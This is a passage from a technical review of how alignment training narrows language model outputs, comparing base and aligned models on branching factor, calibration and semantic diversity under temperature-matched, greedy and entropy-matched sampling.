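The base models' branching factors were typically two to five times those of the aligned models. At the first positions of the output, the ratio could reach ten, with about 12 effective choices for the base model and 1.2 for the aligned one. The task with the highest ratio was random strings, at about 10, and the model family with the lowest was OLMo-2, an open family from the developers of Olmo 3. Alignment had a much larger effect on the branching factor than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt.

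A branching factor of 1.2 is an average, and the number of likely options can vary widely between positions. For example, a model with three equally likely options at one position in six, and only one option at the other five, would have a branching factor of 1.2. Raising the temperature would mostly affect that one position in six, because temperature has little effect where a model is nearly certain.

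The branching factor also tends to fall as the output gets longer, in both base and aligned models. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens with random ones and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped, then generally fell again. The decline therefore seems to come from the model conditioning on its own text, while alignment lowers the overall level and steepens the early fall. The measured gap between two models thus depends on how much of each answer the researcher includes, and a temperature that equalises their branching factors over the first ten tokens may not do so over the next hundred.

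The branching factor also gives every answer the same weight, however long it is, a difficulty that Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) raise in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*. Suppose half of a model's answers have 10 tokens with 1 nat of entropy each, and half have 90 tokens with 0.2 nats each. Averaging over answers gives 0.6 nats per token, or 1.8 effective choices, while averaging over tokens gives 0.28 nats, or 1.3 choices. Base models often write shorter answers than aligned ones, so the choice of average can affect the two models differently.

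Cheng and colleagues instead measure the total entropy of an answer, including the uncertainty about where it will end. They still find that fine-tuning generally lowers entropy, by an amount that varies a lot between tasks. But after they controlled for model family, task, prompt and length, entropy per token correlated with semantic diversity nearly three times as strongly in fine-tuned models as in base models. If that holds up, a nat of entropy does not represent the same amount of semantic diversity in base and aligned models, and a fall in entropy overstates the loss of different meanings.

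Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure, like any entropy of tokens, doesn't track meaning. They found no consistent correlation between the measure and even a simple count of distinct phrases.

### The same models at benchmark settings

Benchmark results often come from temperatures below 1.0. Yang and colleagues tested how much this matters on 200 science and mathematics questions from MMLU, with five worked examples in each prompt. The table gives the average accuracy at three settings and the branching factor at the first.

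| Model | Accuracy at T = 0.6, top-p 0.9 | Accuracy at T = 1.0, top-p 0.9 | Accuracy at T = 1.0, top-p 1.0 | Loss from first to last setting | Branching factor at T = 0.6, top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.0% | 47.0% | 37.0% | 31% | 1.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.0% | 57.5% | 50.5% | 20% | 1.31 |
| Llama-3-70B | 78.0% | 72.0% | 63.5% | 19% | 1.31 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 78.5% | 77.5% | 75.9% | 3% | 1.28 |

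(A top-p of 1.0 means no cut. The loss is a share of the accuracy at the first setting.)

In each pair, the aligned model loses less. Yang and colleagues attribute this to its low branching factor, which leaves the sampler few alternatives. But alignment is not the only thing that matters, since the 70B base model is about as robust as the 8B Instruct model.

The shared sampling setting also determines how much alignment appears to help. At temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.9, the 70B Instruct model leads its base model by half a point, well within the margin of error. At temperature 1.0 without top-p truncation, it leads by more than 12 points, mostly because the base model scores lower than it did at the first setting.

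In the last column, the 8B models have branching factors of 1.35 and 1.31, only 3% apart, compared with the earlier gap of two to five times. The lower temperature is an obvious explanation, since it pushes both models towards one choice per token, and the task differs too. The two-to-five-times figure covers several tasks, including stories and random strings, where a base model has a great deal of freedom. On the MMLU questions, it has five worked examples to imitate. Separating the two effects would require branching factors for the same questions at both settings. The table does show that the gap isn't a fixed property of a pair of models.

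A small difference in branching factor can also accompany a large difference in how varied the two models' answers are, because a 3% difference per token compounds to a factor of 20 over 100 tokens. The 70B models, with branching factors of 1.31 and 1.28, had almost the same average accuracy at the first setting, but the standard deviation of that accuracy with a single answer per question was 27.8 points for the base model and 16.4 for the Instruct model.

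### Which stage of training sharpens most

The developers of OLMo-2 released the model after each stage of training, so Yang and colleagues could measure each stage's effect on story writing separately. In the 7B model, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reduced the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO reduced it by 20.5%. In the 13B model, DPO reduced it more than SFT did, by 25.6% compared with 14.9%.

They also found that, in a set of models from an open RLHF project, SFT lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or PPO (a standard reinforcement learning algorithm) then lowered it to 2.17. This second drop was smaller with a version of DPO that repeatedly collects new preferences on the model's latest outputs.

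Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, measured another family, Zephyr, which builds on Mistral 7B. Average token entropy fell from 1.175 nats in the base model to 1.055 after SFT and 0.776 after DPO, or from roughly 3.2 effective choices per token to 2.9 and then 2.2. Most of the drop in this family came from DPO. We can't draw a general rule about which stage matters most, because there are only a handful of training runs and their results differ.

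Liu also sampled repeatedly from each model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and measured the share of questions for which all of a model's answers fell into one group of similar wordings. This share was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. It varied widely between model families, at 28.5% for the aligned version of Qwen3-14B and 0.5% for Tülu 3.

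Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks (RLVR) may even move the two kinds of entropy in opposite directions. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) compares reasoning models before and after such training, using 32 answers per question at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. It computes one entropy from the token probabilities and another from how often each final answer occurs. According to Liu's summary, token entropy rose while answer entropy fell, meaning the trained models varied more in their wording and reasoning steps but reached the same answer more often. Such a model is "sharper" only in its answers, and matching its token entropy to the starting model's would mean lowering its temperature.

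### A few words can sharpen a base model

Part of the gap in sharpness between base and aligned models may come more from how a text begins than from how the models continue it. An aligned model tends to open in an assistant style, such as with "Sure". Yang and colleagues suspected that base models already become much more predictable after such an opening, and that alignment mainly makes the opening likely.

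They tested this with nudging, a method from earlier work. Llama-3-70B, a base model, writes most of the answer, but whenever its most likely next token has a low probability, the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct writes the next word instead. Most nudges came early in the answer, and the base model's branching factor dropped quickly. On MMLU it dropped more slowly, but still substantially.

The result supports the idea that predictable continuations are already present in the base model. It is less clear how much of the drop comes from the assistant style. The program uses the aligned model exactly where the base model is uncertain, so it removes some of the most uncertain choices whatever words it inserts. A useful control would be to insert words in a different style, chosen with equal confidence.

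Still, the experiment suggests that the prompt affects the comparison. Yang and colleagues gave the aligned models their official chat templates, the standard markup indicating that a model is answering a user. At the same temperature, a base model can have very different branching factors depending on whether it is given no template, five worked examples or an assistant-style opening. A researcher who equalises the temperature but not the prompt may attribute some of the prompt's effect to training.

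### Calibration as a second measure

Calibration can also show whether training has sharpened a model. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 80% are correct. Large base models are often close to calibrated, at least on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. Sharpening a model without adding knowledge makes it overconfident. With two options, raising the probabilities to the power 2.5 and renormalizing turns 80% into 97%, but the answer is still right only 80% of the time. If sharpening is the only change, the temperature that restores calibration therefore also shows how strong the sharpening was.

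*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) examined a model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF. The model seemed very poorly calibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three different evaluations. The same value worked for all three, which suggests that the sharpening was fairly uniform. However, Kadavath and colleagues described this as a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that temperature could not fix. Good calibration on questions with right answers also does not imply that the model would write stories as varied as the base model's.

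Two years later, a single temperature did much less to calibrate other chat models. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that RLHF affects different kinds of tokens to different degrees. Their method adds a small network that uses the model's internal state to predict a separate temperature for each token. They trained it on general instruction data, then measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, on other tasks.

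| Model and test | No adjustment | One temperature | A temperature for each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat, MMLU | 0.228 | 0.175 | 0.092 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat, TriviaQA | 0.150 | 0.065 | 0.061 |

The improvement is large in the first three rows, but not all of it comes from having more temperatures. Xie and colleagues also used a different training objective, which pushes the model towards a uniform distribution wherever its top token is wrong. With two other objectives, the same network reached only 0.149 and 0.226 on the first test. In the last row, a single temperature does almost as well.

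However, the more recent *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) found that one well-chosen temperature worked better than a temperature for each token. Lamb and colleagues sampled several short answers per question from three aligned models, grouped them by meaning, and checked whether the model's confidence in each meaning was justified. Both groups attribute their opposing results to filler words. Xie and colleagues think these words dominate the fitting of a single temperature because so few tokens carry the answer, while Lamb and colleagues think the more flexible method overfits to them. The two studies use different models and measure confidence differently, so they don't settle whether alignment sharpens all tokens by a similar amount.

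It is also uncertain which training stage harms calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites several studies in which calibration deteriorated after SFT and RLHF. One of them attributes this to reward models that favour confident responses whether or not they are correct. But Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* that instruction tuning harmed the calibration of LLaMA-7B, while subsequent RLHF added little harm.

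The training method may partly explain that second finding. Zhu and colleagues ran RLHF with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. In their instruction-tuning experiments, LoRA damaged calibration less than full training did. Their result is therefore weak evidence about RLHF that updates all of a model's weights.

### When valid and invalid tokens mix

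Overconfidence in answers is one way for probabilities to be wrong. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, study another, which bears more directly on diversity. They also call it miscalibration, but their definition involves valid continuations instead of correct answers. They separate two requirements:

- Order calibration: every token that can lead to a valid answer is at least as probable as every token that cannot.
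- Shape calibration: each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid answers that it leads to.

A model that fails the first requirement ranks good tokens among bad ones, and neither temperature nor a top-p cutoff can separate them. A model that fails only the second ranks the right tokens highest but uses a few of them far too often.

To test the model's ranking of tokens, Banayeeanzade and colleagues used prompts for stories, jokes, poems and similar tasks. At a given point in the text, they forced the model to use each of several candidate tokens in turn, including some very improbable ones, and let it complete each answer greedily. A second model then judged whether each result was valid, and its judgments matched human judgments about 81% of the time. In one story, the model had written "In". The candidate ranked 208th produced the misspelling "Ineeded", but the one ranked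 507th produced "Inebriated by the scent of rain", and the one ranked 10,002nd began a good story about an "Eco-Station". Any cutoff low enough to include the two lower-ranked candidates would also include the misspelling.

The trade-off worsened with each successive position tested, up to three. Larger models did slightly better overall. But when at least 80% of the tokens kept had to be valid, the share of valid continuations that remained reachable was low for every model and didn't rise consistently with size.

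To measure how much diversity this loses, the researchers built an artificial sampler that draws the first two tokens only from those already judged valid, then lets the model continue normally. They compared it with ordinary methods, choosing for each the temperature and cutoff that gave the most diversity while keeping at least 80% of answers valid. The artificial sampler reached a semantic diversity of 0.40, against 0.33 for top-k (keeping a fixed number of tokens) and 0.25 for top-p. The ranking is plausible, but the standard deviations are between 0.11 and 0.15, so the exact differences deserve little weight.

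To measure shape, they used tasks in which every valid answer is known, such as naming a random US state or writing random digits. Small imbalances between valid tokens add up quickly in such tasks. Suppose each token is $q$ times as likely as the one ranked above it, and only the top two are valid, so the chance of drawing a valid token is $1 - q^2$. Keeping that chance at 99% or more requires $q$ to be at most 0.1, which splits the valid probability 91 to 9 at best. That gives 1.36 effective choices instead of 2. Over 20 such positions, there are about a million valid answers, but the model has at most about 440 effective ones. Raising the temperature would even out the split, but it would also make invalid tokens more likely.

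Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a general version of this result for distributions that fall off in the same way. The real distributions they measured are less regular. Probabilities fall steeply among the top tokens, then level off into a long tail of valid and invalid tokens, and a higher temperature raises the probability of both.

A second artificial sampler helps to separate errors in the ranking of tokens from errors in the shape of the distribution. It is given the number of valid tokens at each step, but not which ones they are, and keeps that many from the top of the ranking. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to name a random state, this sampler achieved perfect validity and full diversity at a suitable temperature, so the model had ranked the valid tokens correctly and only the shape was wrong. When models had to write digits that met a condition on their sum, even this sampler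 fell short, so the ranking was wrong as well.

*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) suggests roughly where higher temperatures stop being useful. For most of the models it tested, the share of valid outputs hardly changed up to a temperature of 1.5 and collapsed above that. For the Llama 3.2 models and GPT-OSS-20B, the share had already fallen at 1.5.

These results explain why a higher temperature may fail to restore diversity, but they don't show that alignment is the cause. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested 14 models, including some base models, but did not determine how much pretraining, instruction tuning and preference training each contribute to the problem.

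## Experiments that give both models the same temperature

A temperature-matched comparison uses the same sampling procedure for both models, and usually the same prompts and number of answers per prompt. The entropy of the output can still differ, as can the length and quality of the answers. A diversity gap at one temperature therefore does not show by itself whether training did more than sharpen the base model's distribution. Some of these experiments include further evidence on that question.

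### The dispute over mode collapse

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2022 by the pseudonymous researcher janus, compared two models at a temperature of 1. One was davinci, an early GPT-3 base model, and the other was text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. When janus asked whether bugs are real, the base model's replies varied widely, but the tuned model kept replying, in almost the same words, that there is no one answer to this question. The tuned model often gave a single token a probability above 99%.

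Some readers suggested that training had simply lowered the model's effective temperature, so janus raised the sampling temperature. Little changed at 1.4. At 1.9 the text soon became incoherent, but it followed the usual template until the first nonsense token. In another test, janus altered an answer partway through and let the tuned model continue at temperature 0. The model often returned to nearly the same ending. According to janus, the base model did not do this even at low temperatures.

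*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a 2023 reply also from Conjecture, disputed part of this. In one of janus's examples, a story about a lawyer hired by a chatbot, the tuned model kept making the narrator leave early. The reply reports ten continuations of the same story by the base model davinci at a temperature of 0.3. Someone leaves in six of them, and three others get stuck repeating the same few sentences. Ten continuations of one story are weak evidence, but an ending that looked like a product of tuning also appeared in a base model at a low temperature.

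Neither post compared a base model with an RLHF-tuned version of the same model. OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on highly rated samples, not with RLHF as janus first assumed. Commenters on the reply also pointed out that the model descended from code-davinci-002 rather than davinci, so its differences from davinci may not come from tuning. One commenter objected more generally to the reply's use of token entropy, because a model could have high entropy at each token and still end every story at a wedding party. This reportedly happened when OpenAI overtrained a model to write positive text.

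### RLHF and supervised fine-tuning at a temperature of 1

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) ran a much more controlled comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained LLaMA 7B, a base model, to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with RLHF. They sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts from both the SFT model and the RLHF model at a temperature of 1. The RLHF model's summaries varied much less in wording and in meaning than the SFT model's. There was no meaningful difference on a third measure, which uses a separate model to judge whether sentences from two outputs imply or contradict each other.

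The comparison starts from the SFT model, so it doesn't measure how far either model had moved from the base model. It also covers only one task. In initial experiments on general instructions, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful differences in diversity. They suspected that their measures work poorly on long outputs, and noted that RLHF models tend to write longer ones.

They also took one summary for each of many posts and measured how much the summaries differed. Here the RLHF model was only slightly less varied than the SFT model. A lower effective temperature would produce a similar pattern, because summaries of different posts differ even without any randomness.

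Kirk and colleagues also strengthened the penalty that keeps the RLHF model close to the SFT model, hoping to recover some diversity, but diversity fell further. This result is harder to explain, because under the formula for the optimum of RLHF, a stronger penalty should preserve more of the SFT model's distribution. Evidently a real training run can end up some way from that optimum.

### Thirteen models at one setting

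Karouzos and colleagues followed diversity through more stages of training and more kinds of task. Their 13 models, all with 7 billion parameters, comprise the Olmo 3 base model and the products of three training routes:

- Think (three models) learns to reason at length before answering. Its SFT stage uses about 2.3 million worked examples written by two other reasoning models. DPO and reinforcement learning follow.
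- Instruct (three models) answers directly. It starts from the Think model after SFT, then goes through its own SFT on data from a wider range of sources, followed by DPO and reinforcement learning.
- RL-Zero (six models) applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a general mix.

The 15 tasks include summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions on contested topics, and most have 500 prompts. Each model generated 16 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. For the Think models, only the final answer counted, not the reasoning before it. The table shows how average semantic diversity changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's.

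| Route | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at RL | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The average distance between two answers to a prompt fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the final Think model and 0.11 in the final Instruct model. The effective number of meanings among the 16 answers fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8.

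Instruct's SFT stage restored some diversity, even though the loss measured after it was 38%, because it started from the Think model after SFT, which had already lost 62%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to data, since two teachers write in a narrower range of ways than many sources do. That is plausible, but the shared temperature may also contribute. If training on two teachers also produced sharper token distributions, a temperature of 0.6 would remove more variety from the Think model than from the Instruct one. Separating the effect of temperature from that of the data would require the token entropies of both models.

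RL-Zero is a useful control because it shows that a shared low temperature does not make every trained model look collapsed. But the RL-Zero models had also changed less than Instruct and Think. On GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, they answered 50% to 61% correctly with one attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. An AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's about half the time, but preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. So at the same temperature, the base model and the two most heavily trained models produced text of very different quality.

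### More varied wording, less varied meaning

On most tasks, lexical and semantic diversity moved in opposite directions. If alignment only lowered the effective temperature, one would expect both to fall. For stories, semantic diversity fell from 0.54 in the base model to 0.20 in the final Think model, while lexical diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Lexical diversity, measured with an adjustment for length, was higher in the final Think model than in the base model on 10 of the 15 tasks.

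When Karouzos and colleagues lowered the base model's temperature, in a check described below, both measures decreased for stories. Sharpening alone is therefore unlikely to have produced the Think model's results.

The base model's low score for wording may partly reflect looping text, which is common at low temperatures and was also reported in the reply to janus. A temperature of 0.6 could therefore exaggerate the rise in lexical diversity. The temperature probably doesn't account for the whole rise, because the base model still scored only 0.36 at its recommended setting.

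On GSM8K, by contrast, the Think model's lexical diversity fell from 0.45 to 0.32 and its semantic diversity from 0.17 to 0.05. Sharpening could produce both changes, so comparing wording with meaning doesn't rule it out on this task.

The contradiction-based measure changed much less than semantic diversity on many tasks, as it had in Kirk and colleagues' experiment. For stories, it fell from 1.16 in the base model to 1.12 in the final Think model. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions that remained on contested topics reflected different viewpoints or just incoherence.

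### Fewer errors or fewer ideas

Some of the base model's variety consists of mistakes, which few users would want to keep. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured semantic diversity over all 16 answers and over only the correct ones. If training only removed errors, diversity would fall across all answers but stay the same among the correct ones.

On GSM8K, the final Think model's diversity was 0.121 lower than the base model's over all answers and 0.085 lower over the correct ones. So most of the loss was a real narrowing among correct solutions. Across tasks, Karouzos and colleagues put the share of the loss that persists among correct answers at:

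- 83% for instructions with checkable requirements (IFEval)
- 57% to 64% for mathematics
- 38% for short Python programs (MBPP)
- less than 10% for HumanEval, another set of programming tasks

Their tabulated results for the final Think model alone imply higher shares, such as 70% on GSM8K and 65% on MBPP. The order of the tasks is probably more reliable than the exact percentages. The correct-only measure requires at least two correct answers to a question. The base model achieves this on fewer questions, presumably the easier ones, so the two models' scores are based on somewhat different sets of questions. This matters most on HumanEval, where fewer than a fifth of the base model's answers were correct.

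The split would probably change with the shared temperature too. Base models tend to lose more accuracy than aligned ones as the temperature rises, as Yang and colleagues found on exam questions. At a temperature of 1, more of the base model's variety would therefore come from errors, so errors would explain more of the gap.

Narrowing among correct answers reduces the benefit of sampling several answers and taking the most common one. On GSM8K, this kind of majority voting raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%. It added only 0.4 points for the final Think model, whose 16 answers mostly agreed already. Think was still far more accurate, so a user would choose it whether taking one answer or a majority vote over 16.

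### What the temperature check covers

The developers of Olmo 3 recommend sampling the base model at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.7. A critic could object that the shared setting put it at a disadvantage. Karouzos and colleagues therefore sampled the base model again at its recommended setting and compared the results:

| Measure | Average change on moving from the recommended to the shared setting |
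|---|---|
| Semantic diversity | −11% |
| Lexical diversity | −18% |
| Diversity based on contradictions | −3% |

They conclude that a change of this size can't account for a 62% loss at SFT. This answers the critic well, because the recommended setting would have made the base model look more diverse on average, which would have widened the gap with the aligned models.

However, the 11% is a poor measure of how much temperature matters, because the check changes two settings with opposite effects. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 reduces randomness, while raising top-p from 0.7 to 0.95 lets more tokens through. For the base model in the earlier four-token example (0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1), only the first two tokens survive at the recommended setting, and the effective number of choices is 1.98. At the shared setting, three survive and the effective number rises to 2.72, despite the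 lower temperature.

The results by task are consistent with these opposing effects. Semantic diversity fell by 32% on MBPP and 22% on TruthfulQA, but by only 4% on WildBench, a collection of real user requests. On news summaries, it fell by 18% for XSum but rose by 10% for CNN/DailyMail. To isolate the effect of temperature, Karouzos and colleagues would have had to change it while holding top-p fixed.

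The check also leaves out the aligned models. The main worry about a shared temperature is that sharper models may need a higher one to show the variety they have. Testing this requires raising the temperature of Think and Instruct. The base model responded weakly to a change of settings, but a sharper model might not, because sharpening can make entropy either more or less sensitive to temperature.

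Karouzos and colleagues nevertheless state in their abstract that diversity collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning by changing how one runs the trained model. Their own evidence is an experiment in which they made the Think models answer without reasoning first. Diversity stayed low on most tasks, and accuracy dropped. This suggests that the reasoning format isn't what keeps diversity low on those tasks, but the experiment did not test a higher temperature. For evidence about temperature, they cite Verine and colleagues, who studied other models.

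Even the experiment without reasoning had less uniform results than the conclusion suggests. On summaries of Reddit posts, the final Think model's semantic diversity doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. So a change at inference time did restore most of the measured diversity on this task, but it also made the summaries considerably worse. An AI judge preferred them to the reference summaries 13% of the time, down from 38%.

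### Greedy decoding as a control

The same problem affects accuracy. Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) encountered it in *Entropy Regularization* with a training method that deliberately sharpens a model. They compared two ways of fine-tuning the same instruction-following model on worked solutions, so neither of their models is a base model.

Ordinary SFT rewards a model for giving the demonstrated solution a high probability. It is indifferent to whether the remaining probability goes to other correct solutions or to wrong ones. Dhanakshirur and colleagues added a penalty on entropy, so that for a solution of $N$ tokens the model minimises

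$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[-\ln \pi(y_i) + \lambda H_i\right]$$

where $\pi(y_i)$ is the probability of the $i$-th token of the solution given the text before it, $H_i$ is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution at that point, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The hope is that a more concentrated model wastes less probability on wrong answers.

They then sampled several answers per problem at a temperature of 0.8 with no top-p cut. The penalised models did much better. The penalty may have trained them to favour better solutions, or it may only have sharpened their output distributions, so that sampling them at 0.8 was like sampling the ordinary model at a lower temperature. Dhanakshirur and colleagues acknowledge that sampled accuracy at a fixed temperature can't distinguish between these explanations.

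They use greedy decoding as a control. Temperature never changes which token is most likely, so greedy accuracy cannot improve just because the effective temperature fell. The table gives accuracy with ordinary SFT and at the best penalty strength for each measure. The first two rows use a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and the third a 7-billion-parameter one.

| Benchmark | Greedy, ordinary SFT | Greedy, with penalty | Sampled, ordinary SFT | Sampled, with penalty |
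|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 49.1% | 58.2% | 38.3% | 57.3% |
| MBPP | 52.7% | 57.1% | 42.2% | 52.4% |
| MATH | 42.0% | 47.2% | 37.0% | 46.8% |

The gain is about twice as large with sampling: 19.0 points instead of 9.0 on GSM8K, 10.1 instead of 4.4 on MBPP, and 9.8 instead of 5.2 on MATH. Choosing the best penalty on the test problems somewhat inflates all of these gains, and MBPP and MATH had only 200 test problems each.

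Dhanakshirur and colleagues interpret the larger gains under sampling as a sign that the penalty removes probability from wrong answers, as intended. It surely does, but lowering the temperature has the same effect. On GSM8K, switching the ordinary model from sampling to greedy decoding raises its accuracy by 10.9 points without further training, which is more than half of the 19-point gain under sampling. The penalised model, whose distribution is already sharp, gains less than a point from the same switch. The 9-point gain under greedy decoding is better evidence that training changed which solutions the model assigns the most probability.

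Greedy decoding is in one respect a stronger control than adjusting the temperature. Its output stays the same as long as the top token at each position does, even if training sharpens the distribution at some positions more than at others.

It does not rule out sharpening of whole answers, however. Suppose a model starts with token A 40% of the time and token B 60% of the time, with one way to continue after A and ten equally likely ways after B. Greedy decoding picks B. Squaring the probability of each whole answer gives the A answer a weight of 0.16 and the ten B answers a combined weight of 0.036, so greedy decoding now picks A. If greedy decoding improves after reinforcement learning, which rewards whole answers, the gain could therefore still come from this kind of sharpening.

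If base models are more prone than aligned models to loops at low temperatures, greedy decoding may lower their accuracy for reasons that have little to do with what they can solve.

Greedy decoding can't serve as a control for diversity across repeated answers to a prompt, because it returns the same answer every time. Every model then has zero diversity, and its pass@k equals its pass@1 for any $k$. Greedy decoding also ignores the probability of every token except the most likely one at each step, so two models with identical greedy answers can still differ enormously in the rest of their distributions. It could still help with the comparison that Kirk and colleagues made across different posts, since that needs only one summary per post. If the models still differed in diversity across posts under greedy decoding, one model would be writing more similarly about different things, and a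 lower effective temperature for each token could not explain the difference.

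## Experiments that match entropy

An entropy-matched comparison keeps sampling random, unlike greedy decoding, and gives both models about the same amount of randomness. If the aligned model's answers are still less varied, a lower effective temperature can't be the whole explanation. But researchers can choose among several entropies to match, and their choice can determine the result.

### The procedure

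An entropy-matched comparison has four steps:

1. Choose an entropy, such as that of the first token or the average over all the tokens of an answer.
2. Measure it for one model, usually the base model, at a reference temperature.
3. Change the other model's temperature until its entropy agrees.
4. Sample both models at these settings and compare them on something other than entropy, such as pass@k.

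The target can also be a fixed entropy instead of another model's entropy. *Multi-Mask Diffusion Language Models for Few-Step Generation* (2026) compares several ways of generating text, first all at temperature 1 and then with each method's temperature tuned until its samples reach a set entropy.

If training only sharpened the model, raising every next-token distribution to the same power, then matching entropy would make the two models identical, and every other measure should agree apart from sampling noise. A clear difference at matched entropy is therefore evidence against pure sharpening. Agreement is weaker evidence for it, because two models can have equal entropy but rank tokens differently.

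### Which entropy to match

The first token's entropy is easy to measure, because one pass through the network gives the token's whole distribution. Yang and colleagues found that the gap between base and aligned models tends to be largest at this token. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) also reports that the first-token distribution is sharper after post-training, too sharp for a higher temperature to fix without unacceptable drawbacks. Matching entropy at the first token therefore usually requires a higher temperature than matching average entropy. That temperature is then applied to the rest of the answer, where it may be far too high.

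Average token entropy can also mislead because it doesn't distinguish uncertainty about wording from uncertainty about the answer. In two of the RLVR models that *The Invisible Leash* examined, token entropy rose while the entropy of the final answers fell. The table gives averages over several mathematics benchmarks, in nats.

| Model after RLVR | Token entropy, before and after | Answer entropy, before and after |
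|---|---|---|
| ProRL (1.5B) | 0.44, 0.52 | 1.30, 0.66 |
| DAPO (32B) | 0.18, 0.29 | 1.61, 0.61 |

Matching token entropy would mean lowering either trained model's sampling temperature, while matching answer entropy would presumably mean raising it, so "matched entropy" is ambiguous unless the researcher specifies which entropy. But in three other models that the study examined, RLVR lowered both entropies.

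The match also depends on which text the entropy is averaged over. Experimenters usually let each model write its own answers and average the entropy along them. Changing the temperature then changes the text as well as the distributions, so the average need not rise smoothly, and in principle two temperatures could give a match. If both models are instead run over the same fixed text, every term in the average rises with temperature, so there is at most one match. But the fixed text may contain passages that an aligned model would never write, and its entropy there is a poor guide to its entropy on its own answers.

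With top-p sampling, a researcher can also measure entropy either before or after the cut. Only the entropy after the cut describes the distribution that the program samples from. The two values can differ substantially if the tail holds thousands of improbable tokens.

The researcher must also choose how finely to space the temperatures and which model's temperature to change. A coarse grid may contain no temperature that gives a close match, especially where entropy rises steeply. Raising the aligned model's temperature and lowering the base model's would be equivalent if alignment only sharpened the base model's distribution, but otherwise they compare the models at different levels of randomness. The level also matters for quality, since *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* found that generated text resembled human text less when its entropy was too high or too low.

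### Random integers from base and aligned models

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, tested models on tasks where a good answer is an unpredictable one. The simplest was to generate a random integer from 0 to 10. They used the base version of Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and four aligned versions of each:

- Tülu 3 after supervised fine-tuning
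- Tülu 3 after DPO
- the full Tülu 3 recipe, which adds reinforcement learning
- Meta's own Instruct model

They asked each model for one integer at a time until they had 1,500 valid answers, discarding the small share that did not follow the instruction. The base models came much closer to a uniform distribution. They measured the distance from uniform with Pearson's chi-squared, which adds up the squared differences between the observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. It was roughly ten times higher, or more, for the aligned models. All the aligned models favoured 7, and the Instruct model gave it most of the time. Seven was also the base models' most frequent answer, though by a much smaller margin, so alignment seems to have strengthened an existing preference.

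When asked for ten integers in one answer, three of the four aligned models with 70 billion parameters now had more uniform totals than the base model, because they avoided repeats. A truly random sequence of ten such integers most often contains three repetitions, and so did the sequences from the base models. Every aligned model most often produced no repetitions.

West and Potts also had the models play two games against a program that could see their next-move probabilities and exploit any predictable choice. Each score is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. For the aligned models, the table gives the range across the four versions.

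| Game and model size | Base model | Aligned models |
|---|---|---|
| Rock paper scissors, 8B | −21.6 | −40.1 to −25.4 |
| Rock paper scissors, 70B | −15.0 | −50.1 to −21.3 |
| Hide and seek, 8B | 33.8 | −55.2 to −13.0 |
| Hide and seek, 70B | 51.0 | −38.0 to 6.2 |

The base model did best in every row, but the models played at temperature 1.0 with no truncation. A sharper distribution over moves is a direct disadvantage against this opponent, and a higher temperature would make any model harder to predict. So we can't tell from the game scores whether the aligned models did worse because of a lower effective temperature or a deeper change. The same is true of a small poetry contest, in which human judges rated a base model's poem the most original on all four topics.

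West and Potts checked their integer results for this problem. They sampled the 8-billion-parameter models at temperatures of 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0. For each aligned model, they used the lowest temperature at which the first token after the prompt had at least as much entropy as the base model's. The resulting entropy was often much higher than the base model's, yet all four aligned models remained further from uniform than the base model. West and Potts conclude that the extra entropy came from probability shifting towards invalid outputs instead of evening out across the valid ones.

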